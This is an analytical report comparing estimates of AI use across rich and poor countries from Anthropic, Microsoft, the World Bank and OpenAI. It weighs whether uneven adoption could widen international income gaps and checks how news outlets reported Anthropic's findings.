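The World Bank's figures come from Semrush, a company that estimates traffic to websites. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, used its data to track the 60 most-visited AI tools up to mid-2025, and estimated what share of internet users in each group of countries used ChatGPT. Mahler and colleagues reported visits per internet user for May 2025:

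| Countries by income | Internet users who use ChatGPT | How many times more visits per internet user high-income countries have |
|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | – |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% | 3 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% | 8 |
| Low | 0.7% | Nearly 50 |

Most of the gap between the richest and poorest groups comes from the number of users. About 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, a roughly 34-fold difference. Visits per user must have differed much less, perhaps by a factor of 1.5.

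Misra and colleagues criticise the World Bank's approach because it counts only internet users, which leaves out everyone who is offline. They cite an estimate that only 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access. Access is about 90% in the countries Microsoft groups as the Global North. Adjusting for that difference would raise the gap in ChatGPT visits from nearly 50 times per internet user to more than 150 times per person.

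These figures help answer a question that Anthropic's data leave open, which is whether people in poorer countries use little Claude because they use other companies' chatbots instead. For ChatGPT in 2025, the answer seems to be no. Mahler and colleagues put Claude scores in poorer countries at about a tenth of those in high-income countries, so the gap in ChatGPT use at the bottom may be even larger than the gap in Claude use. (The comparison is rough, because Claude isn't available in some of the poorest countries.)

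The gap also looks similar for lower-middle-income countries. If about 66% of their people are online, as in the Global South as a whole, an eightfold gap in visits per internet user becomes about an 11-fold gap per person. That is close to the 13-fold gap in Claude use between the United States and India in August 2025.

The World Bank has also presented the traffic data as a sign of momentum. Its *Strengthening AI Foundations* reports that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT traffic in mid-2025. But about three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries. If nearly all the other traffic came from high-income countries, the average person there visited ChatGPT about six times as often as the average person in a middle-income country.

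#### What the traffic data miss

The World Bank's figures are based on website traffic, which doesn't include ChatGPT's phone app. If people in poorer countries rely more on phones, and therefore use the app more, the figures exaggerate the gap. Small countries can also produce strange results. Misra and colleagues note that an earlier World Bank ranking put Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, perhaps because of a few very heavy users.

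China is a bigger problem because, as Mahler and colleagues caution, OpenAI has less of a presence there and other companies dominate. Roughly half of the internet users in upper-middle-income countries are in China. If Liu and colleagues included them in the total and almost none used ChatGPT, the rate in the other upper-middle-income countries would be nearly 12%, double the published 5.8%. That would explain why the published figure is so close to the one for lower-middle-income countries.

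The traffic data are also old. Mahler and colleagues published their article in May 2026 using figures from a year earlier.

### Does internet access explain the gap?

Microsoft and the World Bank disagree most sharply about people who are already online. Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates. On average, 23% of internet users there used AI, compared with 20% in the other economies. They concluded that the main barrier is internet access, "not a lack of demand among those already online".

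That is hard to reconcile with the World Bank's finding that internet users in low-income countries hardly use ChatGPT. The choice of countries explains some of the conflict. Microsoft's 15 economies include Pakistan, Guatemala, Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire, none of which is among the very poorest, and many of the poorest countries have only regional averages. Internet users in Pakistan may also be using chatbots that the World Bank's ChatGPT figures leave out.

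The high rates among internet users could also be a result of Microsoft's method, which divides an estimate of AI users by an estimate of internet users. When few people are online, a small error in either estimate can change the rate a lot. Pakistan's rate of 33%, for example, assumes that only about 29% of Pakistanis are online. If 45% were online, the rate would be 21%.

Microsoft's newer averages support a weaker version of the claim. In early 2026, internet access was 90.1% in the Global North and 65.7% in the Global South. Dividing AI use by internet access implies that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 1.8 before this adjustment. Access therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap (measured in ratios), and the rest remains among people who are online.

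Internet users can also differ widely in how much data they can afford and in their digital skills. In low-income countries, a monthly phone package with 5 GB of data costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, according to Mahler and colleagues. They also cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of people there had basic digital skills in 2023. Someone who buys a little data to send messages counts as an internet user but may not use any of it for a chatbot.

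The true gap among internet users probably lies between the World Bank's and Microsoft's figures. The World Bank's probably overstate it because they don't count apps and rival chatbots, and Microsoft's probably understate it because computer owners in poor countries don't reliably represent people who have only a phone.

### How intensively people use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) examines how much ChatGPT users get out of it. OpenAI uses "capability overhang" to mean the difference between what AI can do and what people typically do with it. The report covers more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users.

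OpenAI's main measure is reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually need more of them. OpenAI found that users in the leading countries used three times as much of these "thinking capabilities" as users in lagging countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, well ahead of many richer countries.

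In OpenAI's announcement, *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026) wrote that the gap between countries "isn't driven by income alone". Osborne, a former British finance minister, heads the company's OpenAI for Countries programme.

That is probably true of the measure, but it covers only people who pay for ChatGPT Plus. Both documents sometimes describe the results as use "per person", which readers could take to mean the whole population. A country where one person in a thousand subscribes and uses ChatGPT all day would rank above one where one in ten subscribes and uses it moderately.

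OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT Plus subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually heavy users, because the $20 monthly price is a larger share of income there. The ranking of Pakistan and Vietnam is what one would expect if only the keenest users paid. Anthropic similarly found in its own data that people in poorer countries sometimes bring Claude more complex tasks.

OpenAI's finding shows that some people in poorer countries use advanced AI at least as intensively as subscribers anywhere, but it gives little indication of how many such people there are. It is therefore consistent with the large gap in overall use. OpenAI also reports that small high-income countries such as Singapore and the Netherlands have the highest proportion of people using ChatGPT.

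Results for all account holders, including those who don't pay, are less affected by price. Users in Singapore sent more than three times as many messages about coding as users in a typical country, while for information and creative media the leading countries were only 46% ahead. This suggests that rich and poor countries may differ less in everyday use than in technical work, though OpenAI doesn't break these figures down by income.

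OpenAI also has services to sell to governments. The second half of the report describes them, including programmes for schools, health systems, worker training and cybersecurity, and lists 11 countries that have already signed up. A gap that better training and adoption could close is a much better argument for buying these services than a gap caused by national income, which a government can't quickly raise. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make the data wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with Osborne's claim that differences in use "already translate into real productivity gains". The report's evidence is that workers who use more advanced features say they save more time, which doesn't measure any country's productivity.

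### What firms report

Surveys could check all these estimates, because people and firms can report directly on every AI tool they use. But Misra and colleagues noted in 2025 that few surveys outside the United States were comparable to those of American adults.

In October 2026, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reported that about 23% of formal firms in India say they use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States. The American rate is 1.9 times the Indian rate, almost the same as Microsoft's ratio for individuals. The gap between firms is wider for advanced uses.

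The survey covers only formal firms, but most Indian workers have informal jobs, where AI use is probably much lower. It also counts a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Still, it covers the kind of business use that Anthropic's country figures leave out, and it shows that a sizeable minority of India's formal firms have started using AI.

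### The measures side by side

| Source | What it counts | Date of data | Size of gap | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude conversations per working-age person | February 2026 | United States 16 times India | Other chatbots, China, use through firms' software |
| Microsoft, reported by RYT9 | Working-age people who use AI | April–June 2026 | Global North 1.8 times Global South | Phone use, the poorest countries, how much people use AI |
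| Liu and colleagues | Internet users who use ChatGPT | Mid-2025 | High-income 34 times low-income, 5 times lower-middle, 4 times upper-middle | Apps, rival chatbots, people offline |
| Mahler and colleagues | ChatGPT visits per internet user | May 2025 | High-income nearly 50 times low-income, 8 times lower-middle, 3 times upper-middle | The same |
| OpenAI | Reasoning tokens per Plus subscriber | Published January 2026 | Leading countries 3 times lagging ones, with some poorer countries on top | Everyone who doesn't pay |
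| World Bank | Formal firms that report using AI | Published October 2026 | United States 1.9 times India | Informal firms, how much firms use AI |

Richer countries use AI more on every measure except OpenAI's measure of paying users. The link with income is about as strong in Microsoft's data as in Anthropic's. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per capita. The relationship flattens among rich countries, where use is mostly between 25% and 45%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says use drops sharply below a GDP of about $20,000 per person.

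The size of the gap depends heavily on whether a source counts users or the amount of use. The Microsoft and firm data, which measure whether people or firms use AI at all, show a ratio of about two. Counts of conversations or visits show a ratio of ten or more for countries like India. The ChatGPT user estimates fall in between.

#### Direction of change

None of the sources shows the gap closing. Claude use became slightly more concentrated in early 2026. In Microsoft's data, the ratio stayed about the same while the gap in percentage points grew. Liu and colleagues found in the traffic data that AI use grew faster in countries with higher GDP per capita, so that gap was probably widening up to mid-2025. OpenAI's report has no earlier figures for comparison.

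#### Middle-income countries

Microsoft's estimates show the same scatter among middle-income countries that Strauss found in Claude use. Sri Lanka and the Philippines have nearly identical incomes per person, about $3,800, but in mid-2025, 6% of people in Sri Lanka used AI, compared with 17% in the Philippines. AI use was also higher in South Africa (19%) than in Japan (17%), although South Africa's income per person is less than a fifth of Japan's.

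Microsoft thinks language is one reason for such differences. Its first diffusion report found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where AI models have little text in the local languages to learn from. Malawi is a weak example, because its score in the technical paper is a regional average shared with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique.

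The growth figures are more persuasive. Twelve of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between mid-2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, and Microsoft attributes much of this to models getting better at Asian languages. South Korea led with 43% growth, but the list also includes Thailand (36%), Mongolia (32%), Laos (31%) and Vietnam (25%). All five grew faster than the Global North's average of 20%. Some countries started very low, however. In Cambodia, 25% growth raised the share of people using AI from under 5% to about 6%.

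This differs from Strauss's finding that Claude use grew most slowly in middle-income countries between August and November 2025. The two findings cover different periods, and people in these countries may have adopted other chatbots faster than Claude.

### Chinese models

Counting Chinese models changes measured AI use most for China, which is absent from Anthropic's data. Misra and colleagues estimated that the share of working-age people in China who use AI rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. That made China the largest AI market, with more than 195 million users. The share in the United States, a country several times richer, was around 25% over the same period.

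The real Chinese figure could be even higher. Microsoft has limited telemetry from China, and its list of services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but not ByteDance's Doubao or Moonshot's Kimi, which are both popular there.

Including China makes AI use look considerably more equal across the world's population because so many people live there. It has much less effect on the gap between rich countries and the poorest ones. Liu and colleagues found that several Chinese tools get more than 90% of their traffic from within China, so in 2025 those tools weren't making up for low use of ChatGPT and Claude in Africa or South Asia. Misra and colleagues counted DeepSeek and other Chinese services and still estimated that fewer than 10% of working-age people used AI in most of sub-Saharan Africa.

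## Would uneven use of AI widen income gaps between countries?

Rich countries use AI more than poor ones on nearly every measure, and none of the sources shows that gap closing. For this to widen the gap in incomes as well, four things have to be true:

1. AI raises output per hour for the people who use it.
2. Most of the gain stays in the country where they use it.
3. Early users keep improving, so latecomers can't catch up simply by signing up later.
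4. The resulting advantage is big enough to matter next to everything else that makes countries grow faster or slower.

Anthropic has published evidence on productivity and learning, and two economists have used its data to compare countries. None of this evidence measures national incomes directly.

### How much could AI raise productivity?

Anthropic's estimate of an economy-wide gain of 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade covers only the United States. For this estimate, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations in November 2025 and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken an average of about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

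Anthropic then applied Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It says that speeding up one task helps the whole economy in proportion to the task's share of the economy:

**Gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of all wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))**

If teachers earn 4% of all wages and spend a tenth of their time planning lessons, lesson planning makes up 0.4% of the wage bill. If AI cuts planning time by 80%, teachers plan five times as fast. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, and multiplying it by 0.4% gives a rise of about 0.6% in output per hour across the economy, or 0.06 percentage points a year over ten years. Anthropic added up the contributions from each task in its sample and assumed no gain on other tasks.

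The calculation also assumes that the whole American economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI models don't improve in the meantime. Anthropic therefore described the result as an exercise, not a prediction.

In January, Anthropic recalculated the figure under other assumptions. The last column shows what each yearly gain adds up to over a decade:

| Assumption | Extra growth in output per hour, points a year | Extra output per hour after ten years |
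|---|---|---|
| All the estimated time savings count | 1.8 | 20% |
| Savings reduced for failed tasks | 1.0–1.2 | 10–13% |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest | 0.7–0.9 | 7–9% |
| Both of these | 0.6–0.8 | 6–8% |
| Workers shift towards tasks that AI speeds up most | 2.2–2.6 | 24–29% |

Tasks that AI doesn't speed up can limit how much more a worker gets done. For example, AI may help a teacher plan lessons in a fraction of the time, but she still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, so she can't teach many more pupils.

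The 1.8-point estimate also depends heavily on how Anthropic treats rare tasks. In January, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations it sampled. It chose this cut-off because the result matched the November figure. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points a year.

#### Are the time savings real?

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is good for a model that was given only a title and a short description of each task, but the test didn't cover work outside software.

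Controlled trials have usually found smaller time savings than 80%. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which AI made people slower. Its own estimate leaves out any time people spend checking or correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends.

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Fan and Nguyen, most firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia reported no measurable effect of AI on their productivity. This doesn't rule out large gains later. According to the White House paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026), much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

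So there is good evidence that AI speeds up many individual tasks, but the effect on whole economies is still a projection.

#### What the method would imply elsewhere

Anthropic estimated the gain only for the United States, but its results suggest what an estimate for another country might look like. Software developers account for 19% of the estimated gain, general managers for 6%, and market researchers and marketing specialists for 5%. Restaurants, construction and shops contribute very little, because few of their tasks appear in Claude conversations.

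A country where most people farm, build or sell goods would therefore gain less under this method, even if everyone there used AI as much as Americans do. The mix of jobs alone could widen the income gap.

### How large an advantage would it take?

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much incomes could diverge. In the extreme case, the United States gets the full 1.8 points a year and a poorer country gets nothing. If American incomes start at ten times the poorer country's, and the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, American incomes would be about twelve times as high after a decade. With the lowest adjusted estimate, 0.6 points, they would be about 10.6 times as high.

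Whether the gap widens depends on how fast the poorer country is already growing. If its income per person grows by 4% a year and the richer country's by 2%, an extra point of growth in the richer country halves the pace of catching up, but the gap still shrinks. AI might therefore slow a fast-growing country like Vietnam in catching up, but widen the gap for countries that weren't already catching up.

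These calculations are based on what models could do in 2025. Anthropic noted in January that Claude had become much more capable since the sample was taken, so the gains could be larger. The extra gains would affect income gaps between countries only if they were also unequal.

### What AI saves in different countries

Fan and Nguyen offer the most direct comparison between countries. Their working paper uses five waves of Anthropic's data, from January 2025 to February 2026, although only the last three include country figures. They estimated the cost of the labour that AI saves:

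**Labour cost saved = number of AI conversations × hours saved per conversation × local hourly wage**

They calculated the hours saved from Claude's estimates for each type of task. Modifying existing software, for example, takes an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. This task made up about 4.3% of conversations in February.

The estimate covers other companies' chatbots as well as Claude. It starts with about 200 million Claude.ai conversations a week, a figure based on outside estimates of how many users Claude.ai has, and assumes that Claude.ai has a quarter of the market for professional use. That gives 800 million conversations a week, of which about 34 million are for modifying software. Those conversations save 111 million hours a week, worth $5.6 billion at American pay for computing jobs.

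For the country comparison, they used each country's own wages. Across 86 countries, the total came to $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of those countries' combined GDP. It was very unevenly spread:

| Countries by income | Labour cost saved, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High | 4.2% |
| Middle | About 0.6% |
| Low | 0.1% |

High-income countries accounted for 96% of the total.

If these savings turned fully into output, they would raise incomes by 4.2% in high-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. So far, this very large relative difference in gains would widen a fiftyfold income gap only slightly, to about 52-fold.

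#### How much the estimate adds to the usage data

The result mostly reflects differences in conversations per person. Wages and GDP per person both rise with a country's income, so they largely cancel out when Fan and Nguyen divide the savings by GDP. Fan and Nguyen also assume that a given task saves the same amount of time everywhere. The estimate therefore puts a money value on the gap in Claude use, but it doesn't test whether people in rich countries gain more from each conversation.

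It also assumes that all AI use is spread across countries and tasks in the same way as Claude use. The World Bank's figures on ChatGPT visits suggest that this may be roughly right for countries like India. China is not included.

#### How reliable is the total?

The total of $2.7 trillion is very uncertain. Fan and Nguyen give a range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, depending on the number of Claude conversations and Claude's share of the market. They note that Claude gets only 3–4% of chatbot web traffic, but they chose a market share of 25% because professionals use it more. At 3–4%, the same method would give savings of more than a fifth of GDP, which is hard to believe and suggests that an ordinary chatbot conversation saves far less paid work than the method assumes.

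One reason is that the method counts every conversation that matches a job task, even if the user wasn't working. Helping a student with coursework counts as two and a half hours of a professional's pay. Only about 45% of Claude.ai conversations are for work, and Claude judged about two-thirds of conversations successful in November. If only successful work conversations counted, and they saved as much time as the others, the total would be about 1% of GDP.

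Errors in the number of conversations change the total but not the comparison between countries, because they affect every country in the same proportion. Leaving out coursework would lower the figures most in poorer countries, where it makes up a larger share of use.

Anthropic's privacy rule has the opposite effect, because Fan and Nguyen have to leave out any task with fewer than 15 conversations in a country. A country with 200 conversations in the sample can have at most 13 tasks that meet this minimum, while the United States can have many more. Across the countries in their data, 29% of conversations had no task label, mainly for this reason, and the share is probably much higher in small or low-use countries.

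So 0.1% is probably too low for the poorest countries. But even if the rule hid three-quarters of their conversations and none of those in rich countries, correcting for it would raise the figure only to about 0.4%.

The same rule makes the paper's finding that AI use in poor countries benefits only a few professionals less certain. In 20 of the 81 countries with data from all three waves, every counted conversation belonged to a single group of occupations. Some of that concentration is likely real, but these countries have so few conversations that less common uses would be missing from the data even if they occurred.

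The estimate also leaves out automated use by firms. Using the same method, Fan and Nguyen valued Anthropic's API traffic alone at roughly $1.14 trillion a year, but they couldn't break that figure down by country.

#### Income or regulation?

Fan and Nguyen also looked at what predicts a country's savings as a share of GDP. Income predicted savings when they considered it alone, but not after they added other factors, including the size of the service sector and the IMF's index of how ready a country's regulation is for AI. Regulatory readiness then became the strongest predictor.

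They conclude that good regulation helps countries get more value from AI. But richer countries tend to score higher on regulatory readiness, and the authors acknowledge that this overlap may explain why income stopped mattering. With 86 countries, the data can't show whether better regulation would increase the gains from AI in a country that stayed poor.

### Do the gains stay where people use AI?

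Users in poorer countries may gain more from each conversation. In its brief on India, Anthropic estimated that tasks there would take 3.8 hours without AI and took 14.8 minutes with it, a speedup of about 15 times. The worldwide figures were 3.1 hours and 15.4 minutes, a speedup of about 12 times. By these estimates, conversations in India saved about a quarter more time than the worldwide average.

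India's larger time savings per conversation may come mainly from the kind of work. Software tasks, which tend to save a lot of time, made up 45.2% of Indian use, the highest share in any country. But these savings are far too small to offset India's lower use. In November, Americans had about 17 times as many conversations per working-age person as Indians. If American conversations saved an average amount of time, Americans still saved about 13 times as much time per person.

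The time AI saves in a country doesn't always make that country richer, though. Many Indian programmers work for foreign clients. If a firm in Bengaluru uses AI to finish an American company's software in half the time, it can keep the gain as higher profits or pay. But if its competitors work faster too, it will have to cut its prices, and much of the gain will go to the American client.

The client might also cancel the contract and use AI to do the work. In slides on its divergence report, UNDP warns that automation of call centres and manufacturing threatens the route by which many poorer countries have developed. It says workers in Vietnam and the Philippines could lose jobs and their governments could lack the money to retrain them. If that happened, AI use in rich countries would reduce incomes in poorer ones.

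Other effects work in the opposite direction. If AI makes software, medicines or translations cheaper, people can benefit even in countries where hardly anyone uses a chatbot. Neither Anthropic nor Fan and Nguyen estimate the net effect.

Countries also earn money from building AI, which usage data don't capture. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 totaled more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the European Union. When people elsewhere pay for American chatbots, some of the money goes to the United States. Incomes could therefore diverge even if all countries used AI equally.

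### Do early users pull further ahead?

Early adoption matters much more if people keep getting better results from AI as they gain experience. In March, Anthropic reported that users with at least six months' experience had a 10% higher success rate than newer users.

Anthropic's regressions give the difference in percentage points:

| Comparison | Advantage of experienced users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
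| Conversations about the same narrow task | About 3 points |
| Same task, also adjusting for model, purpose, country and other features | About 4 points |

A 5-point lead is a 10% lead only if newer users succeed about 50% of the time, well below the 67% average for November. The percentage-point figures are probably more reliable.

The adjustments make it unlikely that experienced users succeed more often just because they bring Claude easier tasks or live in different countries. But Anthropic couldn't adjust for differences between the people themselves, such as technical skill.

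People who gave up on Claude are also missing from the experienced group. Suppose a hundred people sign up, and the forty who get poor results quit within six months. The sixty who remain will have a higher average success rate than the original hundred, even if none of them has improved. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Another weakness is that Claude judges whether its own conversations succeeded.

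Even if practice explains the whole difference, it doesn't necessarily give early adopters a lasting lead. A Nigerian who starts using Claude a year after a Dane may reach the same level a year later. For the lead to grow, early users would have to keep improving faster than newcomers, but Anthropic compared only two broad groups, which isn't enough to tell whether they do.

The measured effect is also small. A gain of 4 percentage points on a success rate of 67% means about 6% more successful tasks. Raising Anthropic's estimate of 1.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year by 6% would add less than 0.1 points.

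Learning within firms could matter more. Anthropic notes that companies have historically gained most from new technology when they reorganised their work around it. An insurer that has spent three years rebuilding its claims department around AI has an advantage that a competitor can't get just by buying a subscription. If rich countries have more firms like this, their lead could last, but conversations on Claude.ai can't show whether rich countries do have more of them.

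### Is AI like the Industrial Revolution?

The broader case for divergence relies on history. In December 2025, UNDP warned in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse the "era of convergence", its name for the recent period in which poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones. The underlying report's principal author is Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025).

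UNDP describes two gaps that could increase inequality between countries. One is the capability gap, which concerns who can benefit from AI. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, while six of the region's economies together have more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms.

The vulnerability gap concerns who is likely to be harmed. Poorer countries have less money to retrain workers and weaker systems for regulating AI. They may also host data centres that strain their electricity supply while most of the profits go abroad.

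These figures show that countries are starting from very different positions, but they don't show that AI will make the differences larger. UNDP also expects AI to add about 2 percentage points to the region's annual GDP growth. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, begins his slides by noting that technology forecasts often fail, citing Thomas Edison's prediction that films would replace books.

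#### Arrival and intensity of use

A stronger historical argument for UNDP's view comes from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whose work Schellekens's slides cite. They separated how long a technology takes to reach a country from how heavily people use it once it arrives. Over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how heavily people use them has grown. This helps explain how incomes could diverge even as technology spread everywhere.

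AI seems to be following a similar pattern. It reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. But countries differ much more in the number of conversations or visits than in the number of users, and if history is a good guide, this gap in intensity of use is the one to worry about.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has limits, because its effects built up over generations. If rich countries grew one percentage point a year faster than poor ones, the ratio of their incomes would become about 2.7 times as large after a century. AI would repeat the Great Divergence only if it gave rich countries a much larger yearly advantage or one that lasted for many decades.

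#### The White House's version

In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence. Its paper says AI could "significantly increase the GDP of countries that embrace it", according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). UNDP treats divergence as a danger to prevent, while the Council presents American leadership in AI as a goal. The Council also compares the United States with Europe and China, so the divergence it considers isn't only between rich and poor countries.

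The Council collected nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP, ranging from about 1% over ten years to 45% or more. Each covers either the United States or the whole world, so they give little indication of how countries will share the gains.

Alonso and colleagues (2022), who do address the question, estimated a long-run gain of 4.7% to 19.5% for the United States, depending on which workers AI replaces. According to the Council, the high figure and the divergence between countries both come from the case in which AI mainly replaces unskilled workers. Poorer countries would then lose much of the advantage of cheap labour, one of the main things they can offer investors. This case fits today's chatbots, which mostly help with office work, less well than it would fit factory robots.

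The Council also argues that the lowest estimates already look wrong, because AI investment added to GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive, so the investment figure is not a measure of future productivity gains.

### Why the income gap might narrow

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI is cheap to start using. A nineteenth-century country needed coal, machinery and railways to industrialise, while someone with a phone and an internet connection can use a free chatbot immediately. This low cost probably explains why AI reached developing countries so quickly. It helps much less in the poorest countries, many of which still have usage rates close to 5%, according to UNDP.

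#### Larger gains for less skilled workers

In several experiments, AI has helped weaker workers most. Fan and Nguyen cite a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and helped less experienced and less skilled staff most. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40% and narrowed the quality gap between stronger and weaker writers.

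If the same holds between countries, AI could help a newly trained accountant in Kampala more than an experienced one in London. But these experiments compared people doing the same job with the same tools. They don't show that AI helps a farm worker more than a lawyer, and income gaps between countries come largely from people doing different jobs.

#### Fewer exposed jobs

Poorer countries have fewer office jobs, so AI is less likely to replace their workers in the near future. An IMF study of 142 countries by Cazzaniga and colleagues found that jobs in advanced economies were more exposed to AI, but that those economies were also better placed to benefit because of their digital infrastructure and skills.

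Countries with fewer jobs exposed to AI face less disruption but also have less to gain. UNDP's slides put likely productivity gains at 3–5% in finance and under 1% in agriculture. By this reasoning, AI would do less harm in poor countries but wouldn't necessarily help them catch up.

#### Simple tools for specific problems

Poorer countries may also get large benefits from AI that is very different from Claude. The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for affordable tools that do a specific job and can run on ordinary devices. For example, a farmer could photograph a diseased plant and get advice, or a nurse could use an offline program to decide which patients need a doctor most urgently. UNDP sees similar uses for basic phones in places without broadband.

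Anthropic's usage data wouldn't include any of this, and Fan and Nguyen's method would undervalue it because the method values each hour saved at local wages. If an AI tool finds a serious illness in a village with no doctor, the main benefit is a diagnosis that wouldn't otherwise have happened. An hour of a nurse's pay is a very small part of that benefit.

A program that saves a few farmers' crops in a trial won't affect national income unless millions of farmers use it and can afford the treatment it recommends. The case for small AI, like the case for income divergence, rests mainly on what could happen.

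### What could keep the gap from widening?

UNDP wants governments to invest in skills as well as equipment, and cites One Laptop per Child as a warning. The programme supplied cheap computers to schoolchildren in poorer countries, but many went unused or were misused because schools lacked trained teachers, suitable lessons and reliable internet. Giving people free chatbots could fail for the same reasons.

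UNDP also proposes that countries share the cost of computing power and AI models with their neighbours. South Asian countries, for example, could work together to build language models for their own languages. Fan and Nguyen recommend more and better training data in languages other than English, though their only evidence is that use broadened faster where English is an official language.

UNDP recommends that countries with the least capacity start with electricity, internet access and affordable devices. It says countries further along should turn successful trials into national services, while the most advanced should work on competition and international rules. Matching priorities to a country's starting point seems sensible, since an AI course is of little use to someone without electricity, but UNDP does not estimate how much any of these measures would reduce the income gap.

 

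Anthropic also treats skills as central, writing in January that "expanding access alone will not suffice". Its training programme in Rwanda addresses both skills and price by teaching the basics of AI and giving some graduates a free year of Claude Pro. The programme also introduces future professionals to Anthropic's own product, and it leaves open who will pay after the free year ends.

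## Did the news coverage report the findings accurately?

News outlets got most of Anthropic's numbers right. But several reported a conditional remark about living standards as a finding or a prediction, and some implied that a stable gap in Claude use was growing.

### How the story spread

Anthropic published its report on 15 January 2026. That day, Fortune ran *Worried about AI taking your job?* (Goldman, 2026), which covered the report as news about jobs rather than about the gap between countries.

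The Financial Times focused on the gap in AI use between countries. Its article that day was *Rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns*, by Hammond, Criddle and Murray. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told the newspaper in an interview, "If the productivity gains ... materialise in places that have early adoption ..."

McCrory said only that living standards "could" diverge, and only if AI raises productivity and the gains appear in the places that adopted it early.

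McCrory also said that leaving the technology to market forces "may not be sufficient to drive high enough adoption rates", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption Expansion Warned to Deepen Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*, a South Korean account of the Financial Times article. Anthropic's report doesn't discuss market forces, so he went further in the interview than he and his co-authors had in writing.

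Other outlets then reported on the interview. Gizmodo, an American technology site, ran *Anthropic (an AI Company) Warns That AI Will Worsen Inequality*. The Hans India, an English-language Indian newspaper, published two similar articles, *Anthropic Warns AI Boom Could Deepen Global Inequality as It Enters India* and *Anthropic Warns AI Boom Could Deepen Global Inequality as It Launches India Office*. All three credit McCrory's remark to the Financial Times. Both Hans India articles also quote a sentence from Anthropic's report with the word "coursework" replaced by "[educational]", so the quotation probably came from a version someone else had edited.

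Two more articles quoted the report at greater length and didn't mention the interview: *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and *AI widens global economic gap as productivity gains lag* in Outsource Accelerator, a website about outsourcing.

### How the warning got stronger

The Financial Times headline kept some of McCrory's uncertainty with the word "risks", and The Hans India used "could". Gizmodo used "will", which turned the warning into a prediction. Outsource Accelerator went furthest by writing "AI widens global economic gap", which describes something already happening. Its headline attributed this claim to Anthropic, which had not measured any country's income.

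Gizmodo's article was more careful than its headline. Gizmodo questioned whether AI had raised productivity, citing an MIT study in which 95% of businesses that had invested in generative AI had yet to make a net return. It also noted that living standards don't always rise with productivity. American workers have nearly doubled their productivity over the past half-century, but their wages haven't kept up. McCrory's remark doesn't address that problem, and neither does most of the other coverage.

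Gizmodo paraphrased McCrory as saying that living standards could diverge "if productivity gains materialize", but left out the other condition, about where those gains occur. Under that wording, any gains from AI could widen the gap, even if Nigeria gained as much as Norway.

The headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says Anthropic flagged a "widening" divide, but the article contradicts this by quoting Anthropic's statement that high-use countries were not pulling away. Outsource Accelerator also quotes that statement in full, under a headline about a widening gap.

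### Checking the claims

The table compares recurring claims with what Anthropic reported in January.

| Claim | Where it appeared | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence that poorer countries are catching up | Gizmodo, The Hans India | No evidence of that, but also none that high-use countries were pulling away |
| Rich countries are adopting AI faster | Gizmodo, The Hans India | Use per person was higher in rich countries, and the gap was stable |
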